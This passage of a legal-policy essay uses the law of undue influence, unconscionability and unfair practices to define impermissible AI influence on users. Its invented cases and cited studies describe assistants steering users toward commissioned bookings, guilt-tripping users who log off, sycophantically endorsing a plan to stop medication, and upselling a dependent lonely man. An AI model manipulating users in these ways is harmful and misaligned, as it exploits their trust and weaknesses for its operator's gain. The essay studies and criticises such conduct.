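# Defining impermissible AI influence with the law of undue influence, unconscionability and unfair practices

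## Manipulation that breaks no rule, and the standards courts use

Manipulation influences a person by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, rather than by giving them reasons to weigh. AI chatbots can do this because people now ask them for advice on purchases, health, money and family. Courts and regulators have long dealt with the same kind of influence between people and firms, mostly by applying general norms instead of lists of forbidden words. The main norms are undue influence, unconscionability, deception and unfairness. The case law on them could provide criteria for what an AI system may not do to its users.

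Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for a quiet hotel near a conference. Two hotels fit equally well, one at $180 a night and one at $240. The assistant recommends the $240 hotel and truthfully praises its quiet rooms and short walk to the venue. It does not mention that the company that runs the assistant earns a commission on the more expensive booking. The traveller takes the advice and pays an extra $60 a night for no added benefit.

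A developer who checks the assistant against a list of banned outputs will find no violation here. The list might cover threats, slurs and false claims about products, but it cannot cover praise for hotels, because most such praise is harmless and some is useful. The fault lies in the assistant's choice of which true things to say, and in a payment that appears nowhere in the conversation. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how language models distort facts when they have a goal to serve, draws on older research showing that people mislead one another in the same way, by selecting, framing and ordering facts to suit their purpose.

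A rule that every statement must be accurate would prevent some manipulation, but not all of it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had the model GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale when the model was free to lie, and by about 4.6 points when it was instructed to argue accurately and truthfully. False claims may explain part of that remaining effect, since 5.9% of the model's checkable claims were false even under the stricter instructions. But a second experiment, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Humans and language models tried to persuade people to choose particular answers. Flattery and technically true but misleading statements, which few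 lists of banned outputs would include, each predicted success independently of the messages' other features.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

The influential *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes these by what happens to the target's own capacity to decide. Its running example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late.

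Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means giving people reasons they can weigh. The manager might argue that summer shoppers come in the evening, so working late would earn the staff more commission. She might also offer overtime pay, which changes their options. In both cases, the staff can see her aim and can refuse.

Coercion means removing every acceptable alternative. If the manager credibly threatens to fire anyone who goes home, the staff have no real choice, but they fully understand their situation and can explain afterwards why they stayed.

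Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. The manager deceives her staff if she makes that threat without the authority to fire anyone.

On this account, manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator steers the target's decisions toward the manipulator's own ends without the target's awareness, usually by exploiting a cognitive or emotional weakness. Deception is one way to do this, but Susser and his co-authors argue that "the truth can also be used to control our decision-making". They give two cases of a martini lover who ought not to drink. In the first, friends openly put fine martinis in front of him and he gives in. They tempted him but did not manipulate him, because he knew what they were doing. In the second, friends who want him to stay sober post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know he will see them, and he decides not to drink. This is manipulation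 because the friends concealed their part in his decision, even though the decision was better by his own standards.

Some manipulation is open, which is a problem for this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are fairly obvious and which people commonly call manipulative. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which nothing is hidden. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, tells her repeatedly over a weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels.

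Susser and his co-authors anticipate such cases and deny that they are manipulation. On their view, a person who knows she is the target of a guilt trip is coerced if she cannot resist it, and moved by bad reasons if she can resist but does not. Klenk replies that the test should depend on what the influencer does, not on whether the target notices. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the hidden-influence view implies that no manipulation took place, even though the salesman acted just as he would have with a buyer who did not notice. Klenk also objects that the view encourages governments to train the public to notice manipulation when they should be restraining manipulators.

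Klenk's argument is stronger, at least for anyone who has to judge a product. If a company sends the same message to a million users, some will see through it and some will not, and it would be odd to call the message manipulative only for those who did not. Whether influence is hidden still matters a great deal in practice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave 488 people advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw running labels of its tactics and incentives shifted their beliefs 78% less than those who did not.

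So concealment is good evidence of manipulation, but manipulation doesn't require it. The broader definition, influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides instead of giving reasons, covers both the secret commission and the guilt trip. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation similarly, as circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason. The broader definition has unclear boundaries, and some philosophers doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will fit everything people call manipulation. The encyclopedia also reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against manipulation. Courts have generally taken an approach like Sunstein's.

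### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court or agency supplies the content of a standard afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, both for the judge and for the person trying to work out in advance what is allowed. Rules can also cover harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct.

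A rule might forbid a companion, meaning a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, from ever saying that it will be hurt. That rule would stop a user from writing a sad scene in a story with the companion, but would still let the companion say it will sit alone in the dark until morning. The developer could ban that sentence too, but a language model can produce endless variations, and commercial pressure to keep people talking may well lead it to the ones that are still allowed.

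The US Congress faced this problem in 1914, when it wrote the Federal Trade Commission Act. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC, the agency that enforces the Act, recalled that Congress had used general terms because it thought any complete list of unfair practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. The committee that settled the text called defining them all "an endless task". The letter cites later cases involving practices that a drafter in 1914 would probably not have thought to list. A furnace company's servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services, and a dance studio's teams of salesmen would not let a customer leave the room before signing.

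This flexibility creates uncertainty. In the same letter the FTC admitted that the vagueness of "unfair" had been "honestly troublesome" for some businesses and lawyers. Decided cases reduce the uncertainty over time, because firms can learn a little more from each one about which practices are unfair. Few cases so far involve chatbots, which is the main reason to look at how the older ones were decided.

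Two of the four most important standards, deception and unfairness in the sense used here, come from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, as Congress later amended it.

| Standard | What it protects | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Undue influence | A person's free decision, against abuse of trust or improper pressure | A court undoes the gift or contract |
| Unconscionability | The weaker party to a bargain, against exploitation | A court refuses to enforce the bargain |
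| Deception | A consumer's accurate understanding of a point that matters to the choice | A public authority acts against the firm |
| Unfairness | Consumers, against serious injury they cannot reasonably avoid | A public authority acts against the firm |

The split in the right-hand column matters for AI because undoing a transaction helps a user who has signed or paid for something, but does little for one who has lost only sleep or a friendship.

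### What a workable criterion must do

A criterion for AI influence has to separate bad influence from ordinary advice. This is hard because an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, and much acceptable influence does not rely on argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions dressing up for a job interview, and appeals to the Golden Rule that ask people to imagine how an act would feel to the person affected, both of which would fail a test that condemned every appeal to feeling.

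It also has to work on evidence that someone can get, which for a chatbot means transcripts of conversations and records of how the system was built and paid for. Transcripts alone will often be insufficient. In the hotel example, nothing in the conversation looks wrong, and only the commission agreement reveals the problem. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a method that is even harder to see. A shopping assistant asks the customer mostly about the feature on which a sponsored product excels. The customer answers truthfully, and a recommender with no information about the sponsorship uses those answers to suggest a product that may suit the customer less well. An auditor would have to examine how the system picks its questions, because the final ranking is based on the customer's answers and not on the sponsorship.

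Transcripts are better evidence of attempts than of results. Akbulut and her co-authors distinguish process harm, the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, a change of belief or behaviour against that person's interest. In their experiments with 10,101 people, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. A criterion therefore has to specify which harm it is about.

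Different judges, whether courts, company reviewers or other AI models, should reach the same answer from the same record. AI models, at least, do much better on questions of fact than on questions of interpretation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that the best AI judge in earlier work, Llama-3 70B, scored roughly 0.65 to 0.70 for agreement with human raters on factual labels and below 0.20 on more interpretive ones. That model dates from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but such a large gap suggests that reviewers should not be asked simply whether a conversation "was manipulative". It is safer to ask whether the operator earned a commission, whether the assistant disclosed it, and whether the user had already said goodbye.

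The last requirement is that the answer should not depend on establishing anyone's state of mind, and the philosophical accounts give less help with this. Susser and his co-authors count hidden influence as manipulation only where someone intended to hide it. Klenk does not require concealment, but his account still depends on a state of mind, because the manipulator has to be careless about whether the chosen means reveals reasons to the target. With a chatbot, there may be no person who had either state of mind. Smith and colleagues note that training can reward agreeable answers and so produce manipulation that nobody asked for. Courts and company reviewers cannot settle whether the model itself has intentions, so a usable criterion has to rest on conduct, incentives and circumstances.

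### Five invented cases

The following cases are all invented. They differ in what the system says, who gains, and what the user loses.

A user tells an AI companion that it is time to log off, and the companion replies that it will be hurt if the user goes. Like Janice's father, the companion is openly guilt-tripping someone, and it isn't trying to sell anything. DiPaola and Calo's *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* repeats a commercial example from the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog, in which a robot vacuum cleaner signals sadness to sell its owner a software upgrade.

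*The paid recommendation.* In the hotel example, an assistant truthfully praises a $240 hotel over an equal one at $180 because of a commission it does not disclose. The practice is plausible enough that researchers have built *TourMart* (2026), a tool for auditing AI travel agents for commission steering.

A developer has trained an assistant on user ratings. One user plans to cut off contact with family and stop taking prescribed medication, and the assistant keeps endorsing the plan. Nobody at the company wanted this, and the user likes the answers. Training on human feedback can make a model's habits more harmful to the people who rate it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that, after such training, true but misleading statements did nearly twice as much damage to users' decisions in a simulated marketplace.

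A smoker asks an AI assistant for help quitting, and the assistant tells vivid, true stories about people whom smoking made ill. The stories work through fear, but a test that condemned them for that reason would be too broad. Susser and his co-authors find the similar graphic health warnings on cigarette packets acceptable because the average person can tell roughly why they are there and how they work. They would object if the alcohol lobby turned out to have paid for the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking. The assistant's stories would likewise be unacceptable if a seller of nicotine gum were secretly paying for them.

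*The lifetime plan.* A lonely man of 79 has talked with an AI companion every day for eight months. The companion mentions a lifetime plan that costs $6,000, and he buys it. Everything it told him about the plan may have been accurate. The purchase is suspect because of the relationship that came before it, together with the price. His age may help him in court more than it should, since a recently widowed man of 45 might have bought the same plan for the same reasons. DiPaola and Calo complain that the law tends to treat vulnerability as a status that a person either has or lacks, so a healthy adult who becomes attached to a chatbot after a trauma gets no special protection.

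## Undue influence: relationships of trust and the burden of explaining

The English doctrine of undue influence applies to purchases like the lifetime plan, where the suspicion comes from a relationship rather than a lie or a threat. In 1807 Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, framed the inquiry as "how the intention was produced". If improper influence produced it, a court will let the person take back the gift or escape the contract, even if they understood the document and wanted to sign it.

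The leading modern account of undue influence is Lord Nicholls's opinion in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (No 2)* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. The court heard eight appeals, all involving wives who had offered their homes as security for the debts of their husbands or their husbands' companies.

### Pressure and abused trust

Lord Nicholls described two kinds of unacceptable conduct. One, which lawyers call actual undue influence, is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other arises when one person takes unfair advantage of influence gained through a relationship with another. For example, in *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), an impoverished father got his inexperienced children to put up their future share of the family property as security for his mortgage debts.

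Abuse of a relationship doesn't require overt persuasion. Someone who trusts another person to look after their affairs may agree to whatever that person proposes, so a bare suggestion can be enough. Likewise, an AI companion that has gained a user's trust doesn't need to flatter or frighten them when it mentions a purchase, and a reviewer searching the transcript for manipulative phrases would find none.

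The courts keep no closed list of relationships. Lord Nicholls asked whether one party had placed enough trust and confidence in the other, and added that even this test misses some cases, because the doctrine also protects vulnerable people from exploitation. Influence alone is lawful. A husband abuses his wife's trust if he manages the couple's money and puts his own interests ahead of hers, but not if he is just too hopeful about his business when he asks her for a guarantee.

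### How the presumption works

Abuse of trust usually happens in private, and the victim may not be able to explain afterwards how it worked. Courts therefore allow an inference, the presumption of undue influence, from two facts that are easier to prove.

The claimant must first prove trust or dependence from the facts, except in a few relationships where the law conclusively presumes that one side had influence over the other. These are parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. Husband and wife are not among them, because there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband a large financial benefit.

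The claimant must then show a transaction that calls for explanation, a condition that comes from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood, taken a vow of poverty and given almost all her property to its head, Miss Skinner. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. Lord Justice Lindley held that a small gift to a trusted person would not by itself raise suspicion. But if a gift was "so large as not to be reasonably accounted for" by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient had to justify it. Miss Allcard still lost, because she sued about six years after leaving the sisterhood, which was too late.

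Some lawyers wanted the House of Lords to drop this second condition. Lord Nicholls refused because, without it, courts would have to presume that every child's birthday present to a parent came from undue influence. He also held that the greater the disadvantage to the weaker party, the more convincing the explanation must be.

Once the claimant has proved both facts, the other side has to produce evidence that the influence was not abused. If it produces none, the claimant will normally win. The father in *Bainbrigge* never came to court, and his children succeeded without any direct evidence that he had pressured them.

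Defendants usually answer that the claimant took independent advice. An English judge said in 1911 that the adviser must have no connection to the relationship and no interest in the outcome, and must clearly explain the nature and consequences of the act to the person. The adviser doesn't have to approve of the transaction, because competent adults may make unwise decisions. But Lord Nicholls pointed out that a person can fully understand what a large gift involves and still make it under someone else's influence, so the court has to decide whether the advice freed the person to choose.

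The presumption is only a way of proving the case. Another of the judges, Lord Clyde, disliked sorting cases into "actual" and "presumed" undue influence because it confuses the wrong with the way a claimant proves it. A claimant who can prove the abuse directly doesn't need the presumption, and can undo a transaction even if it was not disadvantageous.

### The American versions

Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies them in assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. A court decides from the circumstances whether persuasion was unfair. *Real Assent*, an RVCC textbook chapter, lists the unfairness of the resulting bargain and the lack of independent advice among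 those circumstances.

Section 177 also covers persuasion by someone outside the contract. The victim can still undo the contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and has given value or relied on the deal. LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller* summarises a case in which people secretly acting for the buyers persuaded a woman with a history of psychiatric illness to sell her land far too cheaply. She had no independent advice, and the court allowed her to undo the sale.

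California courts have paid more attention to pressure between people who have no relationship of trust. The main case is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had just been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had not slept for 40 hours, when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his best interests at heart and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said they would keep the matter quiet if he resigned at once, but that otherwise the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest. He signed the resignation. The criminal charges were dropped the next month, and the district refused to take him back.

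The court rejected most of his claims. The threat of dismissal proceedings was not duress, because the officials had a legal right, and even a duty, to start them. He had not alleged the elements of fraud, and employment alone does not create a confidential relationship. But he could still claim undue influence, which the court described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". This requires excessive pressure from one side on a person whose capacity to decide is weakened, perhaps only by exhaustion or distress. It does not require a falsehood or a relationship of trust.

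Ordinary sales talk does not amount to undue influence. The court's example was a woman who buys a dress on impulse after a saleswoman has used all her wiles, and who cannot return it just because a friend finds it unfashionable. The court listed seven signs of excessive pressure and said that several together may show that the persuasion went too far. Most of these signs have a plausible equivalent in a conversation with an AI companion.

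| Sign of overpersuasion in *Odorizzi* | Possible equivalent with an AI companion |
|---|---|
| Discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time | It raises a purchase just after the user mentions a death |
| Completion in an unusual place | The user pays in the middle of an intimate conversation |
| Insistence on finishing at once | It presses the user to buy before logging off |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | It warns that it will forget him if he waits |
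| Several persuaders against one person | Several characters run by one company urge the same purchase |
| No third-party adviser for the weaker side | The user discusses the purchase with nobody else |
| Claims that there is no time to consult advisers | It tells him not to bother asking his son |

A reviewer could check nearly all of these against a transcript. The court also said the officials could have acted fairly by meeting Odorizzi in the office a day or two later, explaining the charges and the option of resigning, telling him he was free to consult a lawyer, and letting him think about it overnight. The facts and the choice would have been the same. The court decided only that Odorizzi's account, if true, could entitle him to withdraw his resignation.

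California's legislature later wrote a broader definition, in force since 2014. The text of section 15610.70, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025), defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will, causes them "to act or refrain from acting", and results in inequity. A court must consider four factors:

- the victim's vulnerability, including age, isolation, emotional distress and dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known of it;
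- the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a family member, care provider, health professional or expert;
- the influencer's tactics, including haste, secrecy, control over medication or contact with others, and "use of affection";
- the fairness of the result, including its cost to the victim and any departure from what the victim had previously intended or done.

An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. But a judge can find undue influence without all four factors, as Quinn and Heisler (2019) explain to adult protective services staff in *Undue Influence*. Before 2014, victims often had to prove abuse of a confidential relationship, according to Lake County News' *Estate planning financial elder abuse and undue influence*. The California Elder Justice Coalition's *Undue Influence* page describes a screening tool that turns the four factors into a checklist for use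 outside court by protective services staff, who have to work from incomplete information.

Counsel Stack's *California § 15610.70* (2026) places the definition in the state's Elder Abuse and Dependent Adult Civil Protection Act, which protects people aged 65 and over and adults whose disabilities make them dependent, so a healthy widower of 45 would usually have to rely on the older law that the *Odorizzi* court applied.

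### When a bank must see that the customer is advised

In the *Etridge* cases, the wives needed a remedy against banks that had done nothing to influence them. A bank that lends to a husband, with his wife's home as security, usually does not know what he said to her. The House of Lords held that the bank may still lose its security if the circumstances put it "on inquiry" and it then fails to take certain steps.

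The phrase is misleading, as Lord Nicholls admitted, because the bank doesn't have to inquire into anything. He thought that banks could not sensibly question wives about their marriages, and that many wives would be outraged if they tried. He therefore chose a test that a bank can apply from its own paperwork. Whenever an individual guarantees someone else's debts and their relationship is not commercial, the bank must make sure that the guarantor understands the risk, regardless of how much the guarantor trusts the debtor.

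The bank can explain the risk itself, but most banks prefer to rely on a solicitor. In that case the bank must write directly to the wife, tell her why it wants a solicitor's confirmation, and ask her to choose a solicitor. It must give the solicitor the financial details, including the size of the husband's existing debts, and pass on any suspicion that the husband has misled her. It must not go ahead until the solicitor has confirmed in writing that they have advised her.

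Lord Nicholls also set out how solicitors must advise the wife, because the wives' lawyers had argued that the existing system was a charade in which solicitors gave hurried explanations that protected nobody. The solicitor must meet the wife in person without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, go through the amounts involved, tell her that the choice is hers, and check that she wants to proceed.

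The UK Supreme Court made the trigger stricter in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable but financially secure when she met Mr Bishop, who persuaded her to exchange her mortgage-free home and savings for a property he was building. In 2013 he remortgaged that property for £384,000 in both their names. The bank believed most of the money was for a joint investment, but it knew that £39,500, about a tenth of the loan, would pay off his car loan and credit card. After the couple separated and fell into arrears, the bank tried to take the house.

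The trial judge found that Bishop had unduly influenced her, but three courts in turn held that nothing had put the bank on inquiry. The Court of Appeal had looked at the loan as a whole and treated it as joint borrowing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that a lender is on inquiry whenever a more than trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan visibly goes to pay one borrower's own debts. Lady Simler, who gave the judgment, reasoned that the risk of undue influence varies from couple to couple and that lenders cannot measure it. The precautions cost lenders little, so it is better to require them in every case above a clear threshold.

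An AI company could adopt a similar trigger. It would apply whenever an assistant recommends a purchase that pays the assistant's operator more than a trivial amount, or whenever a companion brings up any purchase beyond the ordinary subscription. The company can check both in its own records. In theory it could do better than a bank, because it holds months of conversation and could estimate how dependent each user has become. But it would then be studying its users' weaknesses to decide how carefully to sell to them, and it would have a financial reason to underestimate the risk, both of which a fixed trigger avoids.

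The safeguard is harder to copy. Paying a solicitor makes sense when someone might lose a house, but perhaps not for a $6,000 plan, let alone an extra $60 a night for a hotel. A cheaper safeguard could move the purchase out of the conversation. The company would show the price and the alternatives on a plain page without the companion's name or voice, wait a day or two, and invite the user to talk to someone he had chosen in advance. A pop-up that he could dismiss with one click would be an empty formality, like the one the wives' lawyers complained about.

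The precautions should also prove less for a company that sells its own plan through its own companion than for the bank in *Etridge*. The bank follows the steps to protect itself against the consequences of a husband's misconduct, but the company is in the position of both the bank and the husband. Letting it escape all scrutiny by completing a procedure it designed itself would be too generous. Evidence that it followed the steps should count towards showing a free decision, but a court should still be able to find that the influence persisted despite them.

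### The lifetime plan

The man's claim is easiest to assess under the English presumption. The relationship between companion and user is not on the list of those in which courts presume influence, so he would have to prove that he trusted or depended on the companion. The transcripts are good evidence because they might show that he consulted it before making decisions, told it things he told nobody else, and stopped seeing other people. The House of Lords mentioned a 1971 case in which a secretary-companion took advantage of her elderly employer, so a human paid companion can certainly acquire the necessary influence.

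The company could reasonably reply that the user trusted the companion with his feelings and not with his money, whereas Lord Nicholls's standard description of the presumption refers to trust in the management of financial affairs. This would probably not defeat his claim, because Lord Nicholls also said that dependence and vulnerability can be enough. The company could also reasonably argue that customers normally expect a business to look after its own interests. Courts do not usually treat a bank's relationship with its customer as one of trust, though they have accepted that it can become one.

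The last reply is that nobody can place trust, in the legal sense, in a machine. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, note that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, and that AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. The fact that humans define its purposes may help the man more than its lack of sentience hurts him. If the companion serves purposes that the company chose, a court could treat it as the company's way of dealing with him, without deciding whether a program can itself be an influencer. The company also clearly benefited, because it received the $6,000.

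A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2018) suggested that undue influence might limit the enforcement of contracts that algorithms make with consumers. Rizzi and Skead (2020), in *Algorithmic contracts and the equitable doctrine of undue influence*, examined whether the doctrine could work alongside regulation where algorithms help to form a contract. They were concerned that algorithms seem trustworthy and that people who rely on them may not decide independently. With an AI companion, the user also has a personal relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites research suggesting that a companion's ability to adapt to a user's personality and tastes may increase its influence over his behaviour.

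The man would next have to show that the purchase calls for explanation. Unlike Miss Allcard, he got something in return, so the size of the payment is not decisive. But if the monthly subscription costs $20, he would have to live to 104 for the purchase to save him money. A court would also consider what share of his savings he spent and whether he had ever bought anything similar.

If he succeeded on both points, the company would have to explain the sale. The doctrine would help him most here, because he cannot know why the companion mentioned the plan when it did. The company can find out whether staff instructed the companion to promote the plan, whether training rewarded it for sales, and whether it raised the plan more often with lonely users. A company that could not or would not produce records of these things would risk losing for the same reason as the father in *Bainbrigge*.

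To rebut the inference, the company would need evidence that the man decided freely. It would have a good defence if he had asked about long-term plans himself, discussed the price with his daughter and bought the plan two weeks later. A message from the companion telling him to take his time would be much weaker evidence, because it comes from inside the relationship under suspicion. Proof that he had read and understood the terms would also be much weaker.

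His claim looks plausible but uncertain under English law. It would probably be stronger in California, where the four factors expressly cover age, isolation, dependency and the use of affection, and the company should have known from the conversations that he was lonely. A sudden $6,000 payment after eight months of small ones also departs from his previous course of dealing. His weakest point is excessive persuasion, because the companion only mentioned the plan, so he would have to argue that months of affection were part of the persuasion. If he won, he would get his money back. The court would not compensate him for the eight months, or for losing the companion if the company then closed his account.

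### When there is no transaction to undo

The doctrine does far less to help the user whose assistant kept endorsing a plan to cut off family and stop taking prescribed medication. There is no gift or contract to set aside, except perhaps a subscription. A court cannot cancel a decision to stop taking a drug, and refunding the subscription would not repair the harm.

California's definition comes closer, because it covers causing someone to "refrain from acting", and the listed tactics include controlling medication and the victim's contact with others. But the assistant controlled neither. The user arrived with the plan, and the assistant agreed with it. It is hard to say that this agreement overcame his free will, even if an honest answer would have changed his mind. The statute also requires an inequitable result, and its examples mostly concern money and property. It would not normally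 apply to a user under 65 with no disability that makes him dependent.

Scholars have proposed changing the doctrine in opposite ways. Keren (2023), in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, criticizes courts for reserving it for extremely vulnerable people in close relationships. Digital manipulation exploits weaknesses that everybody has, so she would extend the doctrine to all manipulative contracting. Boyle (2023), in *Undoing Undue Influence*, would remove the vulnerability element, because asking about the influenced person's state of mind has let judges' subjective views into their decisions.

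Boyle's version would be easier to apply to chatbots, since a reviewer could concentrate on what the system did. But it would also remove the strongest part of the lonely man's case. A companion that mentions a plan to a man who talks to nobody else may be abusing his trust, even if the same words would be unremarkable to a contented user with many friends. California offers a compromise by asking whether the influencer knew or should have known of the vulnerability, which a court can answer from the company's records without reconstructing the user's state of mind. Keren's proposal would help the younger widower, but it would need some limit so that the sale of the dress in *Odorizzi* remained valid. It also concerns contracts, so it would not address the medication.

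The gap matters more where no regulation fills it. In *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, Faraoni (2026) asks whether contracts that people sign because of AI manipulation are valid in England and Wales, where the European Union's ban on certain manipulative AI does not apply. The doctrine is still useful alongside a ban, because even if a regulator punishes the company, the customer needs to know whether he has to pay.

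### Treating AI advisers and companions as fiduciaries

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put another person's interests ahead of their own. Fiduciary relationships overlap with those in which courts presume influence, but fiduciary duties apply throughout the relationship, not only when money changes hands. Several scholars have therefore proposed imposing these duties on the companies behind AI advisers and companions. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure in which designers identify whom a system serves, work out those people's best interests, and then build and audit the system for loyalty and care.

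More than a decade ago, Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain suggested treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but courts and legislatures never adopted the idea. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) argues that platforms were the wrong target because they lack a defined purpose, and their users do not really delegate decisions to them or depend on them through trust. AI systems that companies market as advisers, therapists and companions do invite that kind of trust. To decide whether a company owes users a duty of loyalty, Marks would have courts look at how it markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. The duty would forbid kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, and companies could not disclaim it in their standard terms of service.

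Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, explains more fully why the duty might arise. The developer must have control over the user's interests and must undertake, expressly or by implication, to act in them, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Control alone isn't enough, because employers have it over their employees' interests without being fiduciaries. Lange argues that a developer makes the undertaking by designing a system that expresses constant attention and concern and invites people to confide in it. The undertaking is stronger for a companion than for a tool that people use once, but Lange thinks a general assistant can also involve one if someone uses it for months and it remembers personal details.

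This duty would change the analysis of both invented cases. A trustee who invests trust money in a business from which she profits breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because her judgment was conflicted. By the same reasoning, the lonely man would not have to show that the plan was a bad bargain. The company could probably still advertise the plan on its website, since Lange accepts that fiduciaries may run profitable businesses, but it would have much more trouble justifying a sales pitch from the companion.

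Lange's distinction between kinds of training signal helps analyze the medication case. Ratings that measure satisfaction are an imperfect guide to what benefits users, so relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the ratings reward harmful agreement but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. The duty of care also requires developers to look for harms that build up over months, which a user reading one reply at a time is unlikely to notice. Lange concedes that this monitoring gives the developer more power over the user.

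Marks believes that courts can impose fiduciary duties now, without legislation. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) disagree in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. They start from the law of agency, under which a principal must control the agent directly. Because users do not control developers, Genasci Smith, Wu and King expect that courts would not find a fiduciary relationship and that Congress or a regulator would have to create one. Their argument is convincing about agency, but trustees and guardians owe fiduciary duties to people who do not control them, and Marks and Lange rely on the broader tradition in which courts find such duties from the facts. A court could therefore accept the Stanford argument about agency and still agree with Marks about AI companions.

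The Stanford proposal is also narrower, because it would cover only AI agents authorized to act for a user, such as one that books travel, starting with regulated fields like health and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could affect an agent's choices, avoid steering that materially harms the user's interests, use the data they collect only for the user's task unless the user agrees otherwise, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. These duties fit the commission on the $240 hotel well if the assistant makes the booking, but they would not clearly cover a companion that only talks.

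In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) considers the objection that AI is a tool, and that nobody owes loyalty on behalf of a tool such as a hammer. Erickson replies that the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the system. Erickson also takes seriously the worry that a loyal assistant would be overbearing. A user who asks about vaping should get the information along with a warning, as they would from a good adviser, though Erickson admits that it is hard to decide which harms justify a refusal.

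The conflict of interest is a more serious difficulty. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to the original information fiduciary proposal partly because the conflict was built into the platforms' business, and because the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Genasci Smith and her colleagues reply that doctors and financial firms already manage duties to both clients and shareholders. Lange thinks the comparison with financial advice is limited, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas engagement may be part of what a commercial model was trained to produce. Fiduciary law requires a conflicted party to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it, or stop the activity. Lange accepts that developers who cannot separate engagement from the rest of training must stop optimising in that way. Courts may well hesitate to impose a duty that could require this of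 an entire industry.

Enforcement would be difficult even with a clear duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not want to rely on private lawsuits, because users usually cannot see disloyal steering and lose too little from it to sue. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would have providers of AI agents register with the FTC and would forbid agents to benefit the provider to the user's detriment.

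## Unconscionability: bargaining weakness, harsh terms and exploitative systems

Undue influence mostly protects people who trusted someone or gave way to pressure. Unconscionability can also protect a customer who did neither, because courts mainly ask whether the stronger side exploited a weakness to get a harsh bargain. So a person could rely on unconscionability against the seller of a chatbot they had used for only a week. American courts use the doctrine mainly to refuse to enforce contracts or clauses. An Australian statute also lets courts penalise a firm for doing business unconscionably, even if nobody identifies a particular victim.

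### Unfair surprise and harsh terms

Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company in Washington, D.C. The store's printed contract had an obscure clause that spread each payment over everything she still owed for, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. In 1962, when she owed only $164, the store sold her a stereo for $514.95. It knew she lived on a government stipend of $218 a month, and she had seven children to support. When she fell behind, the store went to court to take back everything she had bought since the end of 1957.

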